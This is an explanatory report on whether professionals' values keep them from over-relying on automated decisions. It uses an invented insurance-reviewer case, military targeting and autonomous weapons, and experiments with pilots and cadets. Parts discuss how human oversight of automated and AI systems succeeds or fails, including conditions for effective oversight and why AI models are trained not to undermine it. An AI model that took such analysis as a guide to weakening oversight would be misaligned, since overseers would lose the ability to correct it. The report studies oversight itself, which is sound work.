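# Professional values as a check on over-reliance on automated decisions in armed forces and companies

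## What does it mean for professional values to check an automated decision?

Armed forces and companies increasingly use software to recommend whom to strike, whose medical care to stop paying for, whom to hire and whom to lend to. In many cases a trained person, such as an officer or a doctor, still makes the formal decision, and the organisation presents that person as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well this safeguard works depends partly on the person's professional values and on how much freedom the employer allows for acting on them. Professional values are the duties that a trained occupation teaches its members and enforces, and members owe these duties to patients, clients, civilians or the public as well as to their employer.

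In an invented case, a physician reviews claims for a health insurer. Her software recommends that the insurer stop paying on Friday for an elderly man's stay in a rehabilitation clinic. She doubts the recommendation because a physiotherapist has noted that he cannot yet climb stairs, and he lives on the third floor. But she has forty cases to close in the next four hours, which leaves six minutes for each, and reading this file properly would take twenty. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she must write a justification, which goes to a supervisor.

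### Relying too much and relying too little

The physician's software is a decision support system, which recommends, ranks or predicts while a person formally decides. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, distinguishes decision support from decision delegation, in which a system carries out actions itself once somebody has authorised it. The physician's step is called human review because a person must examine the recommendation before it takes effect. If she keeps the man in the clinic, she overrides the recommendation. Her discretion is her authority to decide based on his circumstances, including the stairs, instead of by a fixed rule or score.

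The physician can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The physician makes an error of commission if she wrongly ends a patient's stay because the screen shows Friday. She makes an error of omission if another patient's file contains a dangerous drug combination and she doesn't check because no warning appeared. Kahn and colleagues also describe a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though the figures implied that hundreds of local postmasters were thieves.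 Expertise does not clearly prevent the bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in both novices and experts.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting machine advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, credit the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They list overconfidence in one's own ability and the memory of a machine's past errors among its possible causes. The same people can make both mistakes. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) failed to benefit from correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A profession that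 simply taught its members to distrust software would be replacing over-reliance with algorithm aversion.

Over-reliance is a broader term than automation bias. It means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy in a particular case warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust can cause it, but so can the wish to save time or reduce workload, so even a reviewer who distrusts a system can over-rely on it.

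A good record doesn't show that she has avoided it, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well while merely complying. Appropriate reliance requires them to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The physician could approve all forty recommendations without reading them and still be right 95% of the time if thirty-eight were correct.

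### What makes an occupation a profession

The standard account of the military as a profession comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* (1957) classed officers as professionals alongside doctors, lawyers and clergy. He identified three marks of a profession, which Swain and Pierce (2017) explain in *The Profession of Arms*, a chapter of the US forces' handbook for officers. Expertise is a body of knowledge that takes long education to master and that members apply at their discretion. Huntington called officers' expertise "the management of violence". Responsibility is the duty to use that knowledge in the service of society, which grants privileges in return. Corporateness is the members' sense of being a group apart, along with their influence over who may join, be promoted and stay.

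Expertise could help a reviewer notice that a recommendation is wrong, and responsibility could give her a reason to care about someone other than her employer. Corporateness could give her colleagues who can judge her work by standards that the employer did not write.

Beavis points out in *Huntington is not enough* that Huntington counted only full-time officers who manage violence as members of the military profession, which excluded military doctors, logisticians and technical specialists, whereas current Australian doctrine includes everyone in the forces. The broader definition suits this report better, because the person who checks a machine's output may well be a technical specialist or an enlisted analyst.

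A profession can also lose its claim to know best. Swain and Pierce describe how this happened to officers after 1945. No officer had experience of using nuclear weapons to deter a war, so economists, game theorists and other civilians wrote the classic texts of nuclear strategy. Meanwhile, global communications let presidents and their aides intervene directly in operations. Both developments reduced officers' autonomy. A company that sells software for ranking targets or forecasting recovery times similarly claims expertise in judgments that professionals usually make.

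The sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, asked who controls the work. In his account, the members of a profession control recruitment, training and how they carry out their tasks, and outsiders do not supervise or evaluate them. Alternatively, consumers in a market may control the work, or a central authority such as the state or a firm's management may do so. Freidson (2001), in *Professionalism*, treated professions, markets and bureaucracies as three rival ways of organising work, each with its own logic.

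Two of these logics apply to the physician at the insurer. Under the professional logic, physicians would decide how long a proper review takes, whereas the bureaucratic logic treats six minutes as a staffing decision like any other. The bureaucratic logic brings efficiency pressure, meaning demands for speed, volume or lower cost that reduce the time, staff or freedom available for review. Freidson concluded that attacks on the professions threatened their ethical independence more than their formal privileges. By ethical independence he meant their ability to resist having their knowledge used to maximise profit and efficiency without its benefits reaching all who need them. On that view, the physician could keep her licence, title and salary but lose the freedom that made them valuable to the patient.

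According to Freidson, professions win their protected position by persuading the powerful that laypeople cannot judge the work and must trust members' "dedication, self-discipline and mutual evaluation". He thought that performance rarely, if ever, matched these claims, and that talk of serving the common good means almost nothing unless one also names the conditions that make it possible, such as a reasonably secure income. Powerful clients can also threaten professionals' independence. He cites research on Chicago lawyers suggesting that the prestigious ones, who serve corporations, have less power over their clients than lawyers who serve individuals and small businesses in local neighbourhoods, so prestige is a poor guide to independence. Defence ministries and insurers that employ their reviewers are especially organised and powerful clients.

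### Conscience, code and tradition

"Professional ethics" can mean several different things that could make the physician hesitate because of the stairs. One is her own conscience. She needs no one's permission to feel that sending the man home is wrong, but another physician may not feel the same way.

A profession's code is public, and colleagues or a tribunal can hold a member to it regardless of her private feelings. For officers, Swain and Pierce distinguish between a professional ethic, much of which is written in official documents such as the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and an ethos, the largely unwritten sense of what a member of the profession must be, passed down through custom and story. An officer who has absorbed the ethos does not need to look up the rule, but the rule still applies to officers who have not.

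An institution's tradition of review is different again, because it does not rely on anyone being suspicious or brave. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* gives an example from the Australian artillery. Gunners accept computer-generated firing data for speed, but somebody must verify the data independently and by hand, against maps and safety limits, before the guns fire. The invented insurer has no such check, so the physician reads the full file only if he or she is uneasy and acts on it.

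These sources of restraint are vulnerable in different ways. A manager can quickly remove a manual check from a procedure, but she cannot repeal a medical code, only make it harder to follow. Conscience, code and tradition can each produce internalised accountability, which is a person's sense that they must answer for how they decided, whether or not anyone checks. That sense may outlast the rule or routine that first instilled it.

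### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person may sincerely doubt an automated decision and still not change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to work out when such a doubt will have an effect. They hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions.

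- Causal power. She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not qualify, and neither does a workplace that ignores reviewers' decisions by default; these are "pseudo-options". An option that is real but unattractive does qualify.
- Epistemic access, or access to the relevant facts. She knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her intervention would achieve. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
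- Self-control. She can choose any of the available courses and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, such as watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. A reviewer who cannot be bothered fails here, as does a racist who uses his post to overturn an admissions system's high rankings of people of colour.

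Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so they shorten their definition of effective oversight to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Their conceptual argument classifies the ways oversight can fail but does not show how common each is, and they say that considerable empirical research is needed to link particular workplace factors to the conditions.

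Still, the provisional mapping suggests that professional values mainly supply self-control and fitting intentions, while the employer largely controls causal power and access to the facts. Conscientiousness and motivation, which a profession tries to select for and train, support self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power depends on the intervention options built into the system, and time pressure can damage both causal power and access to the facts.

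Professional values mainly affect reviewers' intentions, but conscientious people also work harder to find things out. Domain expertise improves access to the facts, so an experienced doctor is more likely to see that a diagnosis is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, which would give employers some influence over what seems the most personal condition for oversight. Taking away reviewers' power may also change how they see themselves. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

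Legislation does not obviously ensure that overseers have fitting intentions, such as the wish to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the version of the European Union's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. It required overseers of high-risk systems to be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to understand the system's limits, but the researchers found little in it that corresponded directly to fitting intentions. Professions are among the few institutions that set out to instil such intentions.

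Whether the physician's button for disagreeing gives her causal power depends on her supervisor. If the supervisor routinely restores the software's recommendation, the button is a pseudo-option and her devotion to the patient makes no difference. If overrides usually stand, she has real power, but using it is a burden. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats that burden separately from formal authority, considering whether an intervention is feasible given its effort, its cost and the policies around it. Having to justify an override in writing can sharpen attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through when they think they lack a good enough explanation.

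She knows some of the facts from her medical training, which lets her understand what three flights of stairs mean for a man in his condition. The rest are in a file that takes twenty minutes to read. Whether she stays alert into the fourth hour and wants the right answer for him depends more on her, although a bonus for closing cases would give her a reason to want something else.

Suppose overrides stand, she is alert, and she cares. She reads the man's file in full, and he keeps his bed. If she does the same for five more patients, she has used two of her four hours, and the other thirty-four get about three and a half minutes each. If she reads twelve files in full, the other twenty-eight go through unread. The insurer's staffing limits how many patients can get twenty minutes, although her values can determine which ones do.

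## Why should a professional's judgement ever outrank a calculation?

The physician who keeps the man in the clinic trusts her reading of his file more than the date on her screen. The insurer could reasonably ask why, because if its software predicts recovery times better than physicians do, her twenty minutes might only add cost and an occasional mistake. The case for letting her decide anyway is roughly this.

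1. Some decisions depend on particular facts, and on ways of weighing them, that nobody can fully specify in advance.
2. People with training and experience in a practice can recognise those facts and weigh them.
3. Therefore a decision made without such a person lacks something that it needs.

The conclusion doesn't follow without two unstated assumptions: that only a trained person could supply what is missing, and that she does supply it when she has forty files to review. Most of the objections below are to one of these assumptions.

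### Facts that nobody wrote into the rule

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that law cannot settle everything, because some matters cannot be covered by a general law and need a decree for the case at hand. He compared such a decree to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. He called the disposition to decide this way equity, and thought it better than one kind of justice. An equitable person tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. By that standard, an equitable insurer would sometimes pay for a week that the wording of the policy allowed it to refuse.

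Prudence, or practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), is the ability to judge particulars well. In *Book 6*, Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians but don't seem to become prudent, because familiarity with particulars comes from experience, which takes time. He concludes that we should attend to the undemonstrated opinions of experienced people as much as to proofs, because experience "has given them an eye". The insurer's form therefore looks badly designed, since a good clinician may be right before she can write down why. But this should also worry patients, because a careless or prejudiced clinician has opinions she can't demonstrate too, and an outsider may not be able to tell her from a good one.

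Aristotle was arguing about fixed laws, and software trained on hundreds of thousands of past stays can distinguish far more cases than any statute. It could also account for the stairs if the insurer added a box to the form for the floor on which each patient lives. But the next patient lives on the ground floor with a wife who has just broken her wrist and can't help him out of bed, and the one after that depends on a lift that will be out of order until Tuesday. The insurer could add boxes for these facts too, once somebody had thought of them. A trained person is useful for noticing the facts that nobody thought of, so the argument for judgement is strongest where cases vary a lot and past data are thin. It is weak for a question like how long people usually take to recover from a hip replacement.

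Values are harder to include in a calculation than facts. Suppose the software had every relevant fact and forecast a 10% chance of a serious fall if the man went home on Friday. Somebody would still have to decide whether 10% is too high a risk to take to save a week's fees. Better data would make the forecast more reliable but wouldn't answer that question. The insurer can answer it in advance by setting a threshold, but then a manager has made the value judgement for all patients without knowing anything about this one.

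### What training in a practice adds

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to expect that professionals will notice such things and care about them. *Practices, Governance, and Politics* (Sinnicks, 2014) sets out his account. A practice is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve what MacIntyre calls internal goods, which they could not get in any other way. Money, power and prestige are external goods, because there are many ways to get them. MacIntyre counts architecture, physics, chess and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips, because a set of technical skills is not enough.

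Portrait painting shows how this is supposed to improve people. One of its internal goods is capturing both the sitter's likeness and character. To do this, a painter must accept standards set by earlier painters, keep refining her skills and take fair criticism honestly, which trains her in humility, patience and honesty. Something similar may happen to a doctor who learned on hospital wards among colleagues who would notice a bad discharge. Besides learning about hips, she has come to regard a patient's fall as a failure of her own work, which gives her a reason to ask about the stairs.

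Practices need institutions to house and pay for them, but institutions are mainly concerned with external goods such as money and status. ProPEL Matters' *macintyre on practices and education* (2015) quotes MacIntyre's view that without justice, courage and truthfulness, practices "could not resist the corrupting power of institutions". On this account, the role of professional values is to protect the work when the organisation's interest in external goods conflicts with it. This is close to what Freidson meant by ethical independence. MacIntyre's version is bleaker in one respect, because the practice depends on the same institution that threatens it.

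The physician at the insurer may no longer be engaged in a practice at all. Sinnicks quotes Adam Smith on the man who spends his life "performing a few simple operations" and so loses the habit of exerting his understanding. Clicking through forty recommendations may not amount to practising medicine, just as planting turnips does not amount to farming. If so, the insurer has hired someone formed by a practice and given her work that no longer exercises what she learned there, which risks moral deskilling.

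MacIntyre's account also invites the suspicion that it suits insiders. He holds that only people with experience of a practice know enough to judge whether somebody has met its standards, a feature Sinnicks calls "cognitive closure". The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Disabling Professions* (1977) that professions gain power by defining what other people need and then claiming the sole right to supply it. Richard and Daniel Susskind, in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), describe a "grand bargain" in which society grants professions exclusive control over certain work in return for competent and trustworthy service. They think the professions are failing to keep their side, since most people cannot afford first-rate advice. They argue that people want health or a settled dispute rather than a doctor or a lawyer as such, so a machine that delivers the same result by a completely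 different method would do just as well.

This objection is partly right, because a profession's own word is no evidence that its members judge well. But handing the decision to the insurer's software doesn't remove self-interest, since the insurer saves money when the stay ends. The physician at least owes the patient a duty that a tribunal can enforce. Outsiders are also less helpless than MacIntyre's account implies. They may be poor judges of surgical technique, but anyone can find out whether the man fell on the stairs, and patients can appeal or get an independent second opinion. Sinnicks himself looks to regulation, arguing that outsiders can remove obstacles to good work even if they can't prescribe how to do it. A regulator can, for example, forbid a quota of forty files in four hours. Even the Susskinds allow that there may be moral limits to what people should hand over, such as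 the decision to switch off life support.

### Judgement, calculation and reckoning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to this question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It picked out keywords in what people typed and turned them into questions, as a psychotherapist might. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his 1976 book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which takes in things that mathematics leaves out, such as emotions.

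In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) argued that a computer would learn from a different kind of life, so its intelligence would always be "alien" with respect to some human affairs. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied this and said he could see no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer might become. *The Limits of Computation*, a paper on ELIZA and its successors, quotes a stronger statement from the book, that computers might reach correct decisions in courts and psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

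Weizenbaum did not think that being human was enough to make someone's judgement worth trusting over a calculation. In his reply to McCarthy, he complained that many surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing patients, come to see them as mere objects, and eventually see everyone that way, including themselves. A surgeon needs some psychological distance while operating, but should still see the patient as a whole person. A reviewer with forty files also needs some distance, and could also stop seeing the people in them as whole people.

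In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a 2019 lecture, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between "reckoning" and judgement. For him, reckoning is the calculative kind of rationality that computers excel at, while judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to judgement.

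Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from Cantwell Smith's book that illustrates the difference. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before copying starts, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Cantwell Smith objects that the computer can't distinguish the stick the person meant from whatever is in the slot. Similarly, if a clerk pasted another patient's walking test into the man's file, the insurer's software would produce a forecast for whomever the file described. The physician hasn't met the man either, and she reads the same file. But she understands that it is supposed to be about him, so she can phone the clinic if something looks odd. Cantwell Smith calls this deferring, which means letting the world take precedence when a description doesn't match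 it.

Drossbucket finds the idea of judgement hard to pin down, with some reason. It is quite specific in places, as in the USB stick example, but elsewhere it becomes "something like phronesis" and extends to wisdom, prudence and even virtue. That is a very high standard for a reviewer in her fourth hour of work. Reckoning and judgement are two ways of thinking, and people often do both, so a reviewer who only compares a forecast with a policy limit is reckoning too.

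AI models have also changed a lot since 2019. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model trained this way can set out the reasons for and against sending the man home, point out that his file is inconsistent, and ask about stairs when the form has no box for them. The objection that the model is "only" calculating underneath is weak, because what the patient needs is for the relevant facts and reasons to affect the result, and they can do so here.

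Cantwell Smith could answer that the model has no commitment to anything, since it loses nothing if the man falls. That may be a real difference, but it is hard to devise a test for it that a capable model would fail and a bored reviewer would pass. A better reply comes from the constitution itself. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. So a developer that trains models to weigh reasons does not conclude that they should have the last word. This reply would weaken if people found reliable ways to check a model's values. Weizenbaum's objection would remain, because it did not depend on what machines were unable to do.

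### The proportionality rule as a test

Military commanders regularly have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a decision that resembles a calculation but has no common unit. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. A commander must first take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it, such as choosing a different hour or a smaller weapon, and then weigh the remaining harm against the advantage. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available beforehand, regardless of the attack's outcome.

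Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck full of rockets beside an apartment block. Software estimates that a bomb would kill twelve residents at three in the morning, when everyone is at home, and six at noon. A smaller warhead at noon would kill two but leave a 40% chance that the truck survives. These estimates may well be better than the commander's own, but they don't show how many residents' deaths would be excessive for a truckload of rockets. The value of destroying the truck also depends on the situation. If the enemy will fire the rockets at a town this afternoon, the attack could save dozens of people, but if a ceasefire starts at noon, it might achieve almost nothing.

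A military could decide in advance how many civilian deaths a given military gain would justify, and the United States did something close to this. Its forces used non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. The number was sometimes zero and reportedly thirty for some operations in Iraq. Formally, it determined only who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. But a commander with a limit of ten might easily come to treat nine expected deaths as acceptable without much thought. Whoever chose each number was also exercising judgement, but before anyone knew the particular target. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

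The lack of a common unit for comparing civilian deaths with destroyed rockets is also a problem for defenders of professional judgement, because it is unclear what an experienced commander is judging. Some comparisons are obvious without a unit. Hardly anyone would dispute that killing sixty residents to destroy a single rifle is excessive. In less obvious cases, honest and experienced commanders disagree, and no later measurement could show which of them was right, so it makes little sense to call a commander more accurate than a machine. The law can still require an informed person to weigh the civilians' lives in good faith and be able to defend the result. That is a lot to ask of someone who wants to win the battle, which is why the commander's professional duty to civilians matters.

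Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, because a robot need not fire first to protect itself and does not get frightened or want revenge. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would sit between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It would check each proposed attack and block any that violated constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It would also compare weapons and firing positions to look for a combination that kept civilian harm within a limit tied to the target's military importance.

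Arkin's argument is strong for outright prohibitions. If a hospital is on a no-strike list, software can block an attack on it however angry the crew may be. His governor does much less to settle what counts as excessive harm, because a person still has to enter the target's importance and decide how much harm that importance justifies. Lawyers and officers now make that judgement earlier, in an office. With time to think, they may judge better than a crew under fire, but they have to judge without the details of the case.

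### Weapons that act without a person's approval at the time

If people can make sound judgements in advance, they may not need to approve each attack as it happens. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapon systems as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator intervening further. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that such systems are already in the field. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected one called Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

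Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), argues that weapons can be permissible even if nobody can guide or override them after launch. He points out that requiring a human to directly control every attack would rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that often have to work without a person's involvement. He adds that nobody can recall a grenade or an artillery shell either, and that soldiers control these weapons by deciding where, when and how to use them. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that human control depends on the policy loop.

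Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible operator who knows this could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. She could also limit its range and flying time, load a list of markings it must not strike, add a camera, or require several sensors to agree. If she understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, it is what Wood calls a "will-extending" system, and she remains responsible for the results. If a bulldozer driver still died, Wood thinks the operator would have lacked control over that outcome, as can happen with a grenade, but not over her weapon.

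Another of Wood's examples shows that a person can have full control of a machine without considering somebody it might hurt. A smart thermostat keeps his office at a temperature that feels right to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says, rightly, that the thermostat was under his control all along and that he forgot about his colleague. An operator could likewise control the anti-tank weapon and never think about the farmers, even though her control makes her responsible for weighing their lives.

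Whether she can do this before launch depends on how much might change afterwards. An officer planning a one-hour mission over empty desert can think through most of what the weapon could meet, but nobody planning a week-long mission over a city can know who will be near a target days later. Wood accepts much of this. He says responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says his argument is not necessarily a case in favour of such weapons. He assumes that states and companies act in good faith, which is reasonable for his purpose but leaves out organisations that know the right precautions and skip them to save time.

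Wood thinks decision support systems may create greater moral and legal hazards than autonomous weapons, even though a person approves every strike. Someone deploying an autonomous weapon has to think about the targets and bystanders beforehand, whereas someone using decision support often gets involved only after the system has made a recommendation, which then frames everything she considers. She may come to trust the system more than herself and simply defer to it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". He describes such users as "cogs in a machine". He relies on earlier research into automation bias and framing, and he grants that decision support can improve a person's judgement if the design and training are good. His comparison is a little unfair, though, because it compares a diligent weapons planner with a deferential analyst. A lazy planner could copy last week's settings, and a careful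 analyst could form her own view before seeing the recommendation.

Still, his argument requires revising the conclusion that a decision made without a trained person lacks something. The trained person must have considered what matters at a time when she knew enough about it and could still change the plan, but she doesn't always have to be there at the last moment. A planner who excludes the farmland may meet that condition even when an analyst who approves a strike in a few seconds does not.

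### Being right and giving people their due

There are two arguments for protecting a professional's judgement. One is that she is more likely to be right. This can be tested, and researchers who have compared experts with statistical formulas have often found that the formulas do at least as well. The other is that an organisation owes the people it affects a decision by a human being, even if a machine would be right as often. Weizenbaum made the second argument. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

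The difference between defending physicians' judgement as more accurate and defending a patient's right to a human decision matters most when the two claims conflict. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the software alone would wrongly end 20 stays and physicians would wrongly end 30. The accuracy argument would then support using the software, and anyone defending the right to a human decision would have to explain why it justifies sending ten more patients home too soon.

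Weizenbaum's reasons were partly about dignity. In his reply to McCarthy, he noted that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient and the surgeon lose by it. He held that treating anyone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. *The Limits of Computation* also quotes his 1972 warning that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", no one has a basis for challenging it.

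Being able to challenge a decision is important, but it doesn't always require a human to make the decision. A legislature could make the insurer legally responsible for its software, require it to give reasons and let patients appeal to a person. Written reasons from a machine might even be easier to contest than a doctor's hunch. The remaining argument for human judgement is the value of having another person consider your situation before deciding what happens to you. Some patients would accept a higher risk of error for that, while others would much prefer the lower error rate. Weizenbaum wrote as though no human being should accept a machine's grounds for a decision, but patients are entitled to disagree with him, and an insurer could ask them which they prefer.

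Nobody can consult the residents beside the truck or give them reasons before the bomb falls, and those it kills cannot appeal. All the attacker can do for them is consider their lives seriously beforehand, so in one way the case for a human decision is stronger in war than in insurance. But the residents presumably care most about staying alive. If a machine reliably killed fewer civilians, it would be hard to justify to them a rule that kept it out of the decision. A partial solution is to let software block a strike but never authorise one. The residents would then benefit from Arkin's governor, and a person would still have to decide that the attack was worth their lives.

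These arguments apply only when a professional actually makes the decision. If the physician clicks to agree without opening the man's file, the man gets a decision as accurate as the software, but nobody has considered his case, even though the insurer can still tell him that a doctor reviewed it.

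## Do trained professionals catch wrong machine advice more often than other people?

The insurer's physician may read the man's file and still agree with a bad recommendation. Researchers have tested whether professional training makes this less likely by giving pilots, officer cadets, radiologists and other doctors machine advice that the researchers knew was wrong, then counting how many followed it. Some of these groups resisted the bad advice better than people with less training did.

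It is harder to say why professionals catch wrong machine advice more often. They are usually better at the task than other people, and they sometimes know more about the software. They have also gone through professional formation, the years of training and membership in which people learn an occupation's duties as well as its techniques. If their resistance to wrong advice comes entirely from skill, an employer could get the same protection from a skilled person with no professional values.

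### Pilots and students in the 1990s

Much of the early research came from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA on automated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

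Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time. They still responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), because the aid was usually right. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

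Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must verify everything. But students who had it explained to them that people tend to make these errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. The explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

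Professional pilots could do just as badly as other people. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false report of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots knew the professional standard they had not applied, because they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists, so the equipment could make a large difference even within one profession.

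In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested whether accountability would help. Experienced pilots of aircraft with "glass cockpits", which show flight information on screens, flew scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable to the experimenters had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This suggests that internalised accountability might help.

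The researchers found this link in an analysis they made after the flights. It doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful, because nobody had randomly assigned them to feel that way. A cautious pilot may both check her instruments and describe herself as accountable, in which case strengthening her sense of accountability might change nothing. A pilot who has just checked everything may also infer that she must have felt responsible. Researchers who look through their data for other differences will sometimes find one by chance, too. Pilots' accounts of their own decisions were also not fully reliable, since they tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

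Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Finding this link in both groups makes chance a less likely explanation, but it also means that the link isn't unique to professionals. A profession may be good at making people feel accountable, but some undergraduates felt accountable without belonging to one.

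Accountability imposed from outside has helped students in at least one experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's demand adds little, while students start with less at stake. This is only a guess, because the pilots and students did such different tasks.

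### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets took part in May 2025 through a compulsory international relations course. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn ran for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). To match the cadets, the 2026 study included only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

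Everyone had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had ten or seven seconds for each one, with some of its features partly or fully hidden.

After answering, respondents usually received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Respondents could then keep their first answer or change it. In one of the nine experimental conditions, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

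The main comparison covers the easier trials with AI advice, because respondents could see enough of the aircraft in them to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

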